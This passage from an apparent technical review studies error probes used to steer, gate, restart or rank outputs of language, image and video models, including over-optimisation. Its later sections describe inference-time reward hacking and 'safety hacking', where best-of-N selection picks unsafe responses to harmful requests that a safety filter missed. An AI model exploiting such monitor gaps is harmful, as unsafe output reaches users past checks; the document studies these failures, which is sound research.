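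The researchers steered with the probe's weights, with differences between average activations, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. In one comparison on 256 puzzles, the difference in averages corrected five wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong. The optimised vector corrected five and made three wrong, while the probe's weights corrected three and made seven wrong. When the researchers steered more often, more answers changed, mostly for the worse.

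Nwadike and colleagues did not derive the optimised vectors from a detector, so the vectors' failure suggests that probes picking out effects instead of causes is not the only problem. A vector that is the same for every puzzle cannot specify the right correction for each one, since the puzzle above needs 10 × 50 instead of 6 × 75 and the next puzzle needs a different replacement.

Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction in the looped model from the earlier logic tests, including a probe's weights, the difference between average activations, the gradient of a probe's score and three small trained networks. None consistently improved success on new questions. One of the networks, trained by trial and error with a reward for right answers, did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These results are weaker evidence than the medical and ChainSearch experiments because the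 tests were small and the directions came from older probes rather than the one that could rank attempts at the same question.

More computation did help the looped model. On 50 new logic questions with two attempts each, passing every token through the layers twice instead of once raised the share it solved from 38% to 84%. A probe also helped decide which answers to trust. When the system answered 70% of the questions, its accuracy was 92.6% if the probe helped choose them, compared with 88.4% if they were chosen using visible features such as length and output confidence.

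### Changing whether the model answers

Abstaining is the same response to every question, so one vector might be enough to control it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four options and a fifth option to abstain. They selected 25 questions on which the model was much more likely to answer than abstain, and 25 on which it was only slightly more likely to answer. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between its activations on the two sets reflected confidence rather than accuracy.

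Adding this difference to the activations made the model answer more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

For every 100 questions, the model therefore went from about 20 right and 14 wrong answers to about 50 right and 43 wrong. The extra answers were right about half the time. Steering changed how often the model answered but did not make it better at choosing among the options. The strong effect on abstention is less surprising because Kumaran and colleagues built the vector using a definition of confidence based partly on how unlikely the model was to abstain.

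A direction can be useful for controlling abstention even if it explains little about how the model normally decides to abstain. Che and Li steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature that rises for names the model does not recognise. Steering very strongly raised abstention from 33% to 79% on questions about unfamiliar things, though edits that large may have other effects. Setting the feature at the name to a high value from its normal range raised abstention by only 1.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

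Sadeghi and Becker show that this kind of steering removes uncertain errors much more often than confident ones. They asked their three models 4,000 factual questions, drawing one main answer and five random samples for each. A wrong answer counted as uncertain if no sample was right and at most two repeated the main answer, and as confident if at least four samples repeated the same wrong answer. Steering towards "unknown" turned 44%, 30% and 18% of the uncertain errors into abstentions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but only 5%, 4% and 2% of the confident errors, which a user would find hardest to notice.

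Steering also made the models abstain on some questions they had answered correctly. To reduce this loss, Sadeghi and Becker steered only when a probe indicated that no right answer was likely. They also tested using the spread of probabilities for the answer's first token to decide when to steer. Each cell in the table gives the approximate number of uncertain errors that became abstentions, followed by the number of right answers lost. The first figure is calculated from the reported percentages.

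| Model | Steering every question | Probe gate | Output-confidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 / 63 | 52 / 21 | 72 / 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 / 14 | 31 / 4 | 28 / 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60 / 5 | 57 / 4 | 59 / 4 |

The fairest comparison sets the strength of ungated steering so that it loses as many right answers as the probe gate does. In this comparison, the gate turned more uncertain errors into abstentions in all three models: 29% against 25% in Llama, 25% against 12% in Qwen and 17% against 15% in Gemma. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had required the gate to keep at least 80% of the benefit of ungated steering while losing at most half as many right answers. The probe gate met this target only in Qwen, and the output-confidence gate met it only in Llama. Choosing when to steer was useful, but basing that choice on activations had no consistent advantage over basing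 it on output confidence.

### Supplying a right answer

Getting a model to abstain seems easier than getting it to supply a missing answer. Abstaining requires raising the probability of one known response, while correcting errors requires a different response for each question. This would also help explain why MERA's largest gains came on tasks with a few fixed labels.

The same experiment by Sadeghi and Becker included wrong answers for which at least one of the other samples was right. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models, while a random direction corrected 6% in Llama and 6% and 9% in the others. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, and a direction towards "unknown" is a poor choice for recovering facts. Liu's experiment is a better test of whether steering can correct an error when the model is able to produce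 the right answer. It covered questions that the model usually got right and used directions from wrong towards right answers, but steering along them still did not help.

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) reports a clear exception. The researchers told three models to answer maths problems briefly, without an explanation, and compared the activations before right and wrong answers. Steering a few attention heads along the difference raised accuracy on GSM8K by 16 percentage points on average. In one problem, half of Mary's 30 sheep each give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half each give 2 kg. Llama-3.1-8B first answered 15 kg. With steering, it worked out the two amounts and added them to get 45 kg.

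Dutta and colleagues chose which heads to steer by their effect on the output instead of how well they detected errors. Llama's right answers often began with "To", the start of a short derivation, while its wrong ones often began with a dollar sign, which opens a formula. The researchers calculated how strongly each head's direction would favour first words typical of right answers, then steered only the highest-scoring heads. ITI, which selects heads by detection accuracy, lowered Llama's score on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%.

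The vector in *COMPASS* made the model work through the problem instead of answering at once, which is useful for many problems. The model still has to calculate each answer, as the vector did not contain the answer 45. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning has the same effect and was generally somewhat more accurate, but steering used 20% to 70% fewer tokens.

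## Restarting and guiding image and video generation

Signs of failure in a generated image often appear well before the last step, so a system can stop early and restart with a new seed, which strongly influences the result. Stopping at step 5 of 50 wastes only a tenth of the computation needed for a full image. Restarting also doesn't require the system to know how to correct the error, a requirement that makes much steering in language models fail.

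The best-studied failure is a missing object. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* reports that when a prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 2, an open image model, drew all of them in only 30.6% of its pictures. For 79.9% of such prompts, at least one of eleven random seeds gave a complete picture. That figure would be about 98% if every prompt had the same 30.6% chance of success with each seed. Some prompts are therefore much harder than others, and a new seed is unlikely to help with those.

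Automatic detection matters more as models improve. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* notes that images recent models generate from bad seeds look convincing at first glance, so users can easily miss the errors.

### Changing the seed when an object is missing

HEaD+, the detector in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, checks each picture once, at a fixed step:

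1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt while the image model begins denoising.
2. At the chosen step, the system records the cross-attention map for each object's word and computes a preview of the finished picture.
3. For each object, a small network combines the map, the preview and a numerical representation of the object's name, and predicts whether the object will appear.
4. If the network expects every object to appear, the image model continues. Otherwise it starts again with a new seed.

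The preview, which the paper calls the predicted final image, comes from the noise estimate that the model makes at every step anyway. A half-finished picture x_t is a mixture of the clean picture x_0 and noise ε:

x_t = √a · x_0 + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a rises from near 0 at the start of generation to near 1 at the end. Replacing ε with the model's estimate e and solving for x_0 gives the preview:

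x_0 ≈ (x_t − √(1 − a) · e) / √a

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so a decoder converts the result into pixels. By about step 16 of 50, the preview usually shows which objects the final picture will contain.

The researchers trained the network on about 45,000 pictures, made from 4,100 prompts with eleven seeds each. A separate object detector labelled the objects in the finished pictures. The table shows how the choice of step affects the results, in per cent. Time saved is the reduction in the time needed to get one complete picture, compared with finishing every attempt.

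| Step (of 50) | Missing objects detected | Present objects recognised | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2 | 90.2 | 37.7 |
| 8 | 56.9 | 91.1 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 64.4 | 93.6 | 30.0 |
| 25 | 77.0 | 93.4 | 14.2 |

Later checks are more accurate, but they waste more computation on each abandoned picture. False alarms also become more likely as the number of objects grows. At step 5, a complete picture with four objects passes only if the network recognises all four, which happens 66% of the time (0.902⁴), so the system discards about a third of these pictures.

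The time savings come from a simulation, and two of its assumptions look wrong. It counts the full generation time for every good picture the detector stops, even though the run ends at the chosen step. This understates the savings. It also treats every failed picture as missing all the requested objects, which makes failures too easy to detect and overstates the savings. With both corrected, the saving at step 5 for four-object prompts is about 23% if each failed picture lacks one object and 38% if each lacks two.

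The detector relies more on the preview than on the cross-attention maps. At step 25, removing the maps lowered the share of missing objects detected from 77.0% to 74.8%, while removing the preview lowered it to 62.4%. HEaD+ is therefore only partly an internal probe, although it can still detect many missing objects from the maps and the objects' names alone.

Training prompts also affect how much time is saved. *Optimizing Resource Consumption in Diffusion Models through Hallucination Early Detection* (2024) trained an earlier version on prompts that paired one animal with one object. On the newer, more varied prompts, that version cut generation time by 11.6% when it checked at step 8, but made generation 11.7% slower when it checked at step 25.

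To measure the effect on the pictures, the researchers used 1,000 prompts, each asking for a photo of five everyday objects. They checked at step 25 and allowed up to five attempts. If all five failed, the system finished the one with the most predicted objects. TokenCompose is a version of Stable Diffusion with extra training on placing objects, and PixArt-α is a separate model. The table gives the percentage of pictures that contained at least three, at least four, or all five objects.

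| Model | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50.7 | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| with HEaD+ | 65.0 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| TokenCompose | 76.2 | 28.8 | 3.3 |
| with HEaD+ | 81.3 | 35.3 | 4.9 |
| PixArt-α | 83.2 | 42.8 | 8.8 |
| with HEaD+ | 89.2 | 51.7 | 12.7 |

The abstract describes the gains in the middle column as a 6–8% increase in complete pictures with four objects. But the prompts asked for five objects, so many of these pictures still lacked one, and complete pictures stayed rare. Running five attempts halfway and then finishing the chosen one takes 150 steps, as many as generating three full pictures. The paper does not compare HEaD+ with generating three full pictures and keeping the one in which an object detector finds the most objects.

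Restarting improves only what the detector checks. In another test, each prompt named two objects and a position, such as one to the left of the other. HEaD+ raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures that contained both objects from 39.6% to 60.2%, but the share that also had them in the right position rose only from 19.2% to 20.0%. Adding a second output that predicts where each object will end up raised the second share to 33.8%.

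### Predicting quality from early attention

*Diffusion Probe* targets a wider range of failures and reports that different mistakes leave different patterns in the cross-attention maps. When an image has too few copies of an object, attention often collapses onto a single region, and when it has too many, attention often splits into several weak spots.

Their probe is a small convolutional network, a type of network that detects local patterns in images. It takes the maps for the prompt's words and the step number, and outputs one score. They trained it on 15,000 captions to predict how ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, would rate the finished picture. FLUX and Qwen-Image process words and picture regions in a single sequence, so for these models the probe uses the part of the attention that links the two. The table shows the probe's AUROC with maps from different steps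 of a 25-step run.

| Step | SDXL | FLUX | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Accuracy peaks near step 10. The authors use step 5 by default, because it is almost as accurate and costs half as much.

The authors labelled a picture good if its rating was above the median, and they chose test pictures with a wide range of ratings, so these AUROCs do not measure how well the probe separates right pictures from wrong ones. The authors also pooled pictures from different prompts, while choosing a seed requires ranking pictures from the same prompt.

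On that task, using the probe to choose among ten seeds raised the average ImageReward rating from 0.71 to 0.82 for SDXL but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX. Choosing a seed this way took 42.6 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for finishing all ten pictures. But a single picture from a random seed took 14.7 seconds, so a FLUX user would wait almost three times as long for an average gain of 0.04.

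The probe can also be used to select prompts for a language model to rewrite, which only requires detecting difficult prompts. With FLUX, this selective rewriting raised the average rating from 1.02 to 1.10, matching a heavier method that relies on the language model. With SDXL, the rating rose by only 0.01.

A different probe reports much larger gains from choosing seeds. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, read the activations of the denoising network directly, after 20% of the run. They trained their probe to put pictures in the same order as an existing quality measure does, then started five seeds per prompt and finished only the best-scoring one. The cost, as a share of finishing all five, is

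0.2 + 0.8 · (1/5) = 0.36

This uses 64% less compute than generating five full pictures, but 1.8 times as much as generating one. FLUX's average ImageReward rating rose from 0.92 to 1.79.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. In a follow-up on the same model, the probe's choice averaged only about 1.36 among ten seeds and about 1.45 among 100. The best picture from a larger pool should be better, not worse. The probe's rank correlation with the final ImageReward rating is also surprisingly high, at 0.99, compared with 0.76 for *Diffusion Probe* on the same model after the same share of the run.

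Even the lower figure is about 0.4 above the follow-up's average without selection, which was about 0.95. That gain, from choosing among ten seeds, is ten times what *Diffusion Probe* achieved with FLUX. The two experiments used different settings, but the gap suggests that *Diffusion Probe* is better at detecting hard prompts than at spotting bad seeds. Neither paper's main comparison includes picking the best of the finished pictures, which would show how much of the possible gain an early choice captures.

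### Checking a video before it is finished

Videos take much longer to generate than images, so stopping a bad one early saves more time. In *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a system that monitors a single video as it is generated. Its detector uses decoded previews rather than activations, so it is not an internal error probe in the sense used so far.

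The main obstacle was speed. The decoder of CogVideoX-5B, one of the video models Kwon and colleagues used, takes about 4 seconds to produce a preview, roughly as long as a denoising step. They trained a tiny converter that produces a rougher preview in 20 milliseconds. ViCLIP, a separate model that measures how well a video matches a text, scores this preview in another 20 milliseconds. The system tracks the score over several steps and decides around step 10 or 11 of 50.

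If the predicted final score is too low, the system tries up to three remedies:

1. It generates a single frame from the same prompt, which is much cheaper than a video. If the frame matches the prompt clearly better than the video did, the system blends it into the first steps of a new run.
2. Otherwise, a vision-language model compares the failed preview with the prompt and rewrites the prompt, and the video model starts again.
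3. If that run also looks likely to fail, the system tries the single-frame method with the new prompt.

The table gives the extra time each method takes and its total score on VBench, a video benchmark that combines visual quality with how well the video matches the prompt. Regeneration rewrites the prompt and starts again only after the video is finished.

| Method | CogVideoX-5B | Extra time | Wan2.1-1.3B | Extra time |
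|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.778 | – | 0.789 | – |
| Regeneration | 0.793 | 44% | 0.815 | 51% |
| Early intervention | 0.800 | 17% | 0.805 | 20% |
| Rewriting every prompt first | 0.787 | 4% | 0.815 | 12% |
| Rewriting, then early intervention | 0.813 | 19% | 0.820 | 25% |

VBench itself uses ViCLIP to measure how well a video matches its text, so the system could have raised its score just by favouring videos that ViCLIP rates highly. Two checks make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. With a different scoring model, the results were almost the same for CogVideoX-5B and slightly better for Wan2.1-1.3B. VideoScore2, an independently trained evaluator, also gave CogVideoX's videos a higher rating for matching their prompts, 3.96 out of 5 instead of 3.82. Among the videos the system had flagged, the rating rose from 3.55 to 3.91.

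For Wan2.1-1.3B, rewriting every prompt in advance scored higher than early intervention and added less time, so much of the benefit for that model may come from better prompts rather than from detecting failures early. For CogVideoX-5B, early intervention did clearly better than rewriting alone.

*LatSearch* (2026) trains a model to score half-finished videos in their compressed form, without decoding them, and uses the scores to search among candidates.

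### Adding a score to each denoising step

Restarting only selects among pictures that the model would have produced anyway. Guidance changes a picture while it forms. A diffusion sampler moves the picture in the direction that makes it more typical of the training data, which is the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of picture x. To produce only good pictures, the sampler should instead follow the gradient of log p(x | good). By Bayes' rule,

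p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term p(good) does not depend on x, so it disappears from the gradient:

∇ log p(x | good) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(good | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term and a probe can supply the second. In practice, the system multiplies the second by a strength s:

guided score = ∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log p(good | x)

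This is the gradient for a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(good | x)^s. At s = 1, the sampler targets good pictures in their natural proportions. As s rises above 1, it increasingly favours pictures with high probe scores, even very rare ones.

For an error probe, p(good | x) is 1 − p(error). If the probe has the sigmoid form from the first section, the gradient of log(1 − p(error)) with respect to the activation h is −p(error) · w. This gradient points opposite to the error direction and shrinks as p(error) falls. The system then traces it back through the network to find how to change the half-finished picture.

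A one-dimensional example shows what a high strength does. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant and its gradient is −x, and that log p(good | x) rises by 0.5 for each unit of x. The guided score is then −x + 0.5s, which is the score of a normal distribution with mean 0.5s and variance 1.

At s = 1, samples centre on 0.5, well within the data. At s = 8, they centre on 4. Only about one data point in 32,000 lies that far out, so a training set of 100,000 would contain about three. The probe's score there is almost entirely extrapolated from lower values. If quality peaks at x = 2 and then falls, the probe has had almost no chance to learn this, and the guided samples get worse as their scores improve. A probe with the sigmoid form limits this drift because its pull weakens once it predicts little error, but a score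 with no upper limit does not limit it in this way.

### Why practical guidance overshoots

Real systems can steer generation further than the formula specifies. A half-finished picture can still turn out in many ways, and exact guidance would average the exponentiated score over all of them. Most systems use only one or a few predicted outcomes. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out the consequences of this approximation for simple distributions.

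For the same normal data with a score of −(x − 2)², which is highest at x = 2, exact guidance at strength 1 gives samples with mean 1.33 and variance 0.33. According to their formulas, guidance based on a single predicted outcome gives a mean of about 2.15 and a variance of 0.14. These samples vary too little, and their average is past the point with the best score. Using more predictions per step reduces these errors only slowly.

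Dandapanthula and Boffi reduce the problem by weakening the guidance while the outcome is still uncertain. In this example, the guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength by the end.

They also tested FLUX with scores computed from the predicted picture. When the score rewarded brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene to brighten that area. A score for blueness produced blue pictures that lost the artist or the candles. With ImageReward as the score, guidance failed to produce the requested split scene showing a miner above and below ground. Their weaker early guidance kept these elements in the examples they show. None of the scores came from an internal probe, but guidance using a probe that measures only part of what makes a picture good could fail in the same way.

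### Guidance from the generator's own features

*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) was an early method that guided a picture with the model's own cross-attention maps. It addresses what its authors call "catastrophic neglect", in which the model leaves out a subject of the prompt. *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model* (2024) gives its loss as

loss = largest value, over all subjects, of (1 − peak of the subject's smoothed attention map)

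Suppose the prompt asks for a cat and a dog, and the peaks are 0.8 for the cat and 0.3 for the dog. Subtracting each peak from 1 gives 0.2 and 0.7, and the loss is the larger value, 0.7. The sampler changes the half-finished picture to lower this loss, which strengthens the response to "dog". The rule is hand-designed, based on the observation that neglected subjects have weak maps, so it needs no training or examples of errors.

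On the same five-object prompts used to test HEaD+, *Attend-and-Excite* produced at least four objects in 28.0% of pictures and all five in 6.0%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HEaD+ reached 19.5% and 1.8%. Both produced at least three objects in about 65% of pictures.

*Readout Guidance* (2023) instead trained small networks to predict properties such as a person's pose, the depth of the scene or the identity of a face from the features of a frozen image model. At each generation step, the system compares the prediction with a target the user supplies and adjusts the image to reduce the difference. As few as 100 examples were enough to train a usable pose network.

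A test of pose control used 100 pictures of people. Adding the guidance to an existing control method raised the share of correctly placed body points by 30 percentage points, to 2.3 times its earlier level. Generation took 32.7 seconds instead of 10.7, because the system had to compute gradients through the image model. Some pictures matched the target but looked cartoonish or unrealistic, and strong guidance caused visible artefacts.

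These results do not show that guidance with an error probe would work. A pose network predicts a visible property whose target value the user sets. An error probe predicts whether the picture will be wrong, without specifying what a correct picture would look like. As in language models, its score may also depend on signs that merely accompany errors. Probes for layout and style can steer a picture towards a chosen layout or style, but that may not make it more accurate.

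More recent methods use internal features to improve pictures in general. They build on classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image systems already use. It runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The newer methods exaggerate the difference between a weaker and a stronger prediction from the same network:

guided prediction = weak + k · (strong − weak)

If the weak prediction for one value is 0.4, the strong one is 0.5 and k is 2, the result is 0.6. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the weak prediction from an extra output at a middle layer, trained together with the model. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small added component, using pictures the model generated. In *Persistence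 Forcing* (2026), the two predictions differ in whether the model can use structural information it has built up internally.

*Where and How to Perturb* (2025) gets its weaker prediction by disturbing selected attention heads. Some heads affect structure and others affect style, so the choice of heads determines what the guidance strengthens. Too much guidance produces oversaturated or oversimplified pictures, so the authors made its strength adjustable.

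None of these four methods uses a probe trained on errors. They assume that exaggerating the difference between the stronger prediction and the weaker one improves the output. The nearest equivalent to an error probe is the model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which learns people's preferences between pictures from a diffusion model's own features. It accepts half-finished, noisy pictures, as guidance requires. HEaD+ and *Diffusion Probe* also produce scores partway through generation, but use them to choose seeds, prompts or samples for further training of the image model. Neither paper tests the gradients of its scores as guidance.

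### When a new seed works better than guidance

Guidance works only if the score changes gradually. Dandapanthula and Boffi give an example in which half the data lie in a cluster of good outputs and half in a distant cluster of bad ones. The score has one constant value on the good side and a lower constant value on the bad side. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and guidance based on a finite number of predicted outcomes leaves half the samples in the bad cluster. Drawing n samples and keeping the best-scoring one fails only if all n are bad, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which is 87.5% for three samples.

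They found a similar pattern when they asked FLUX for a neon sign with specific words and used a vision-language model to score whether the words were readable. Guidance raised the score without a matching improvement in the sign, while choosing among several seeds improved the result substantially. A sign that spells the wrong word may need a different composition from the start, which is hard to reach through small changes to a half-finished picture.

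Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all the objects in a five-object prompt less than 1% of the time, so trying a handful of new seeds rarely produces a complete picture. *Attend-and-Excite* can do better because a weak attention map can grow stronger step by step, which gives the sampler a gradient to follow.

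## What happens when sampling optimises the probe's score

An error probe is trained on outputs the model produces in ordinary use. When a system selects or changes outputs to improve the probe's score, it favours outputs that the probe overrates. Taken far enough, this can cause over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while accuracy levels off or falls, even if the model and the probe never change. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

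### How far best-of-N can move the output

Selection is easiest to describe with a score that is higher for better outputs, such as one minus the error score. If all the outputs a model could give to one prompt are ranked by this score, each has a position u between 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of N samples lands below position u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). This density is never more than N, so best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample.

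The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the overall shift. It is the average, over the chosen outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made them. For the best of N samples, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives

KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For N = 1,000, it is only 5.91 nats.

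Several earlier papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound and is nearly exact when every individual output is rare. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one right and one wrong, selection can at most make the right answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

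The divergence measures how far the outputs move, but not whether they improve. Suppose score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, both measured in standard deviations above average. The best-scoring of 16 candidates has an expected score of 1.77. Quality rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of score, so the expected quality is 0.88. With 1,000 candidates, the expected score is 3.24 and the expected quality is 1.62. As the number of candidates grows, the score overstates the improvement by a larger amount, but expected quality keeps rising.

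### Rare errors with very high scores

Now suppose the probe mistakenly gives one output in 1,000 an enormous score, regardless of the output's quality. If the N candidates include such an output, sampling selects it, and its expected quality is just the average, zero. The chance that the candidates include no such output is 0.999^N. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen candidate.

| Candidates | Without the mistakes | With the mistakes |
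|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 1.84 | 0.01 |

A test with 16 candidates would barely detect the problem, but with 5,000 it removes the whole gain.

This is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error. It proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the threshold instead rises without limit.

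They also simulated best-of-N with up to 65,536 candidates. The error's standard deviation was usually half that of quality, so the score was a good guide to most outputs. With normally distributed errors, quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never helped.

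Passing the score through a sigmoid doesn't prevent this. The order of the candidates stays the same, so best-of-N makes the same choice.

Whether error probes have heavy-tailed errors is an open question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict how much people would like a response. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, one reward model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the proofs about quality also assume that the error is unrelated to quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems false in practice.

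If a second score picks among the outputs that pass a filter, it can favour the bad ones the filter missed. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) gives an example in which a filter rejects 60% of outputs, correctly accepts 39% and wrongly accepts 1%. The second score is much noisier for the wrongly accepted outputs. With one candidate, about 2% of the outputs that pass are bad, but with 8,192 candidates the system chooses a bad output 99.96% of the time.

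They found a milder version of this in language models. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful requests, removed those that a safety model rejected, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The share of chosen responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model and the same candidates and safety model, it fell to 6.8%. The effect of drawing more candidates therefore depends on both the safety model's error rate and how the reward model ranks the unsafe responses that the safety model misses.

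### Selection with internal signals

In most published results with error probes, accuracy levels off rather than collapses as more answers are sampled. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activation just before a reasoning model gives its final answer, then used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each factual question. The chosen answers were about as accurate as a majority vote at every sample size, even though the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples kept growing. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer occurred.

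A probe's success at choosing among a few candidates may not show what its score responds to. When Kirin sampled four answers per question from the looped model, a probe picked a right one for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, picked a right one for 35. If the probe relies on the same features, sampling many more answers per question would mainly select for tidy answers of a typical length, which can still be wrong.

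*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a failure of this kind in robotics. Success at a robot task is a rare and delayed signal, so the researchers looked for a more frequent one inside Octo-Base, a control model that generates robot actions by diffusion. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features looked promising because they varied with the task and its phase, responded selectively to particular actions, and were associated with success in a small pilot.

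The researchers turned these features into a reward. At each decision, a reranker compared several candidate chunks of actions and selected one with a high reward, without further training. The chunks it selected had much higher rewards than randomly chosen ones. But with the reranker, the robot succeeded in only one of four test episodes in the simulator SimplerEnv, the same result as choosing chunks at random or by random features. It succeeded in all four when Octo-Base ran normally, and in three with the researchers' own manual sampler.

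With only four episodes, a split as uneven as four successes against one would occur about 14% of the time even if reranking made no difference. The random choices did just as badly, so any real drop probably came from swapping chunks rather than from the features. The study does show that a higher internal reward is no evidence of better performance. Similarly, Kirin's adapter, trained to respond to a direction in the looped model, had no clear benefit over one trained with shuffled signs. The reward may have been useful among ordinary actions and misleading among extreme ones, or it may never have distinguished good candidates from bad ones. Varying the number of candidates would help separate these explanations.

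### How much pressure each action applies

The actions a probe can trigger differ in how much they can raise the probability of a wrong output that the probe mistakenly likes.

| Action | Largest possible increase in that output's probability |
|---|---|
| Stopping or declining | None |
| Redrawing until the probe accepts | 1 / (share of attempts accepted) |
| Best-of-N | N times |
| Gradient guidance | No fixed limit |
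| Editing activations | No fixed limit |

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the probe accepts 56% of attempts, so redrawing makes a wrong answer that passes the probe at most 1.8 times as likely as it would be without redrawing. A stricter threshold raises this limit, but allowing more attempts does not. Redrawing with a probe that accepts only 1% of attempts can favour such answers as strongly as best-of-100 sampling.

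Guidance can produce outputs that the unguided model would almost never produce. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's example with normally distributed data, outputs also lose much more variety at higher guidance strengths. At strength 3, exact guidance would leave a variance of 0.14, while guidance based on a single predicted outcome leaves 0.0025. Using a lower constant strength does not reproduce the result of exact guidance.

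*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examines DNO, an earlier method that uses gradients to raise an image's score from PickScore, a model of people's preferences between images. As the number of optimisation steps rose to 30, DNO added unnatural noise to finely textured areas, even though it included a penalty meant to keep images realistic.

Editing activations directly changes the values that the probe reads, so it can improve the probe's score without improving the output.

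### Why an edited activation cannot be its own test

MERA, which steers with the smallest possible edits, gives every activation it edits an error score of exactly α, whether the answer is right or wrong. The probe therefore can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among the edited activations, and its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. A lower average error score after steering shows only that the edits were calculated correctly.

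A second probe on the same layer does not solve the problem. If the first probe's weights are w and the second's are u, the edit changes the second probe's score by

u·h′ − u·h = (α − w·h) · (w·u) / ‖w‖²

In the earlier example, w was (0.3, 0.4), and the edit moved the activation from (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). The score from a second probe with weights (0.5, 0) would fall from 1.0 to 0.7. The score from a probe with weights (0.4, −0.3), at right angles to w, would stay at 0.5. Both results follow from the angle between each probe and w, so neither is evidence about the answer. A useful second measurement has to come from something the network computes after the edit, preferably the finished text.

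Later layers can also undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a language model with the weights of probes for concepts such as happiness. Steering one layer changed the probe's reading there, but the effect disappeared a few layers later and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. Someone who measured only the edited layer would have judged both attempts successful.

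### Limiting N and softening selection

The simplest remedy is to stop adding candidates when accuracy peaks. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold, and their algorithm HedgeTune estimates it from a sample of outputs that have probe-like scores and true quality ratings. If selecting by the score always lowers quality, the right choice is not to select at all.

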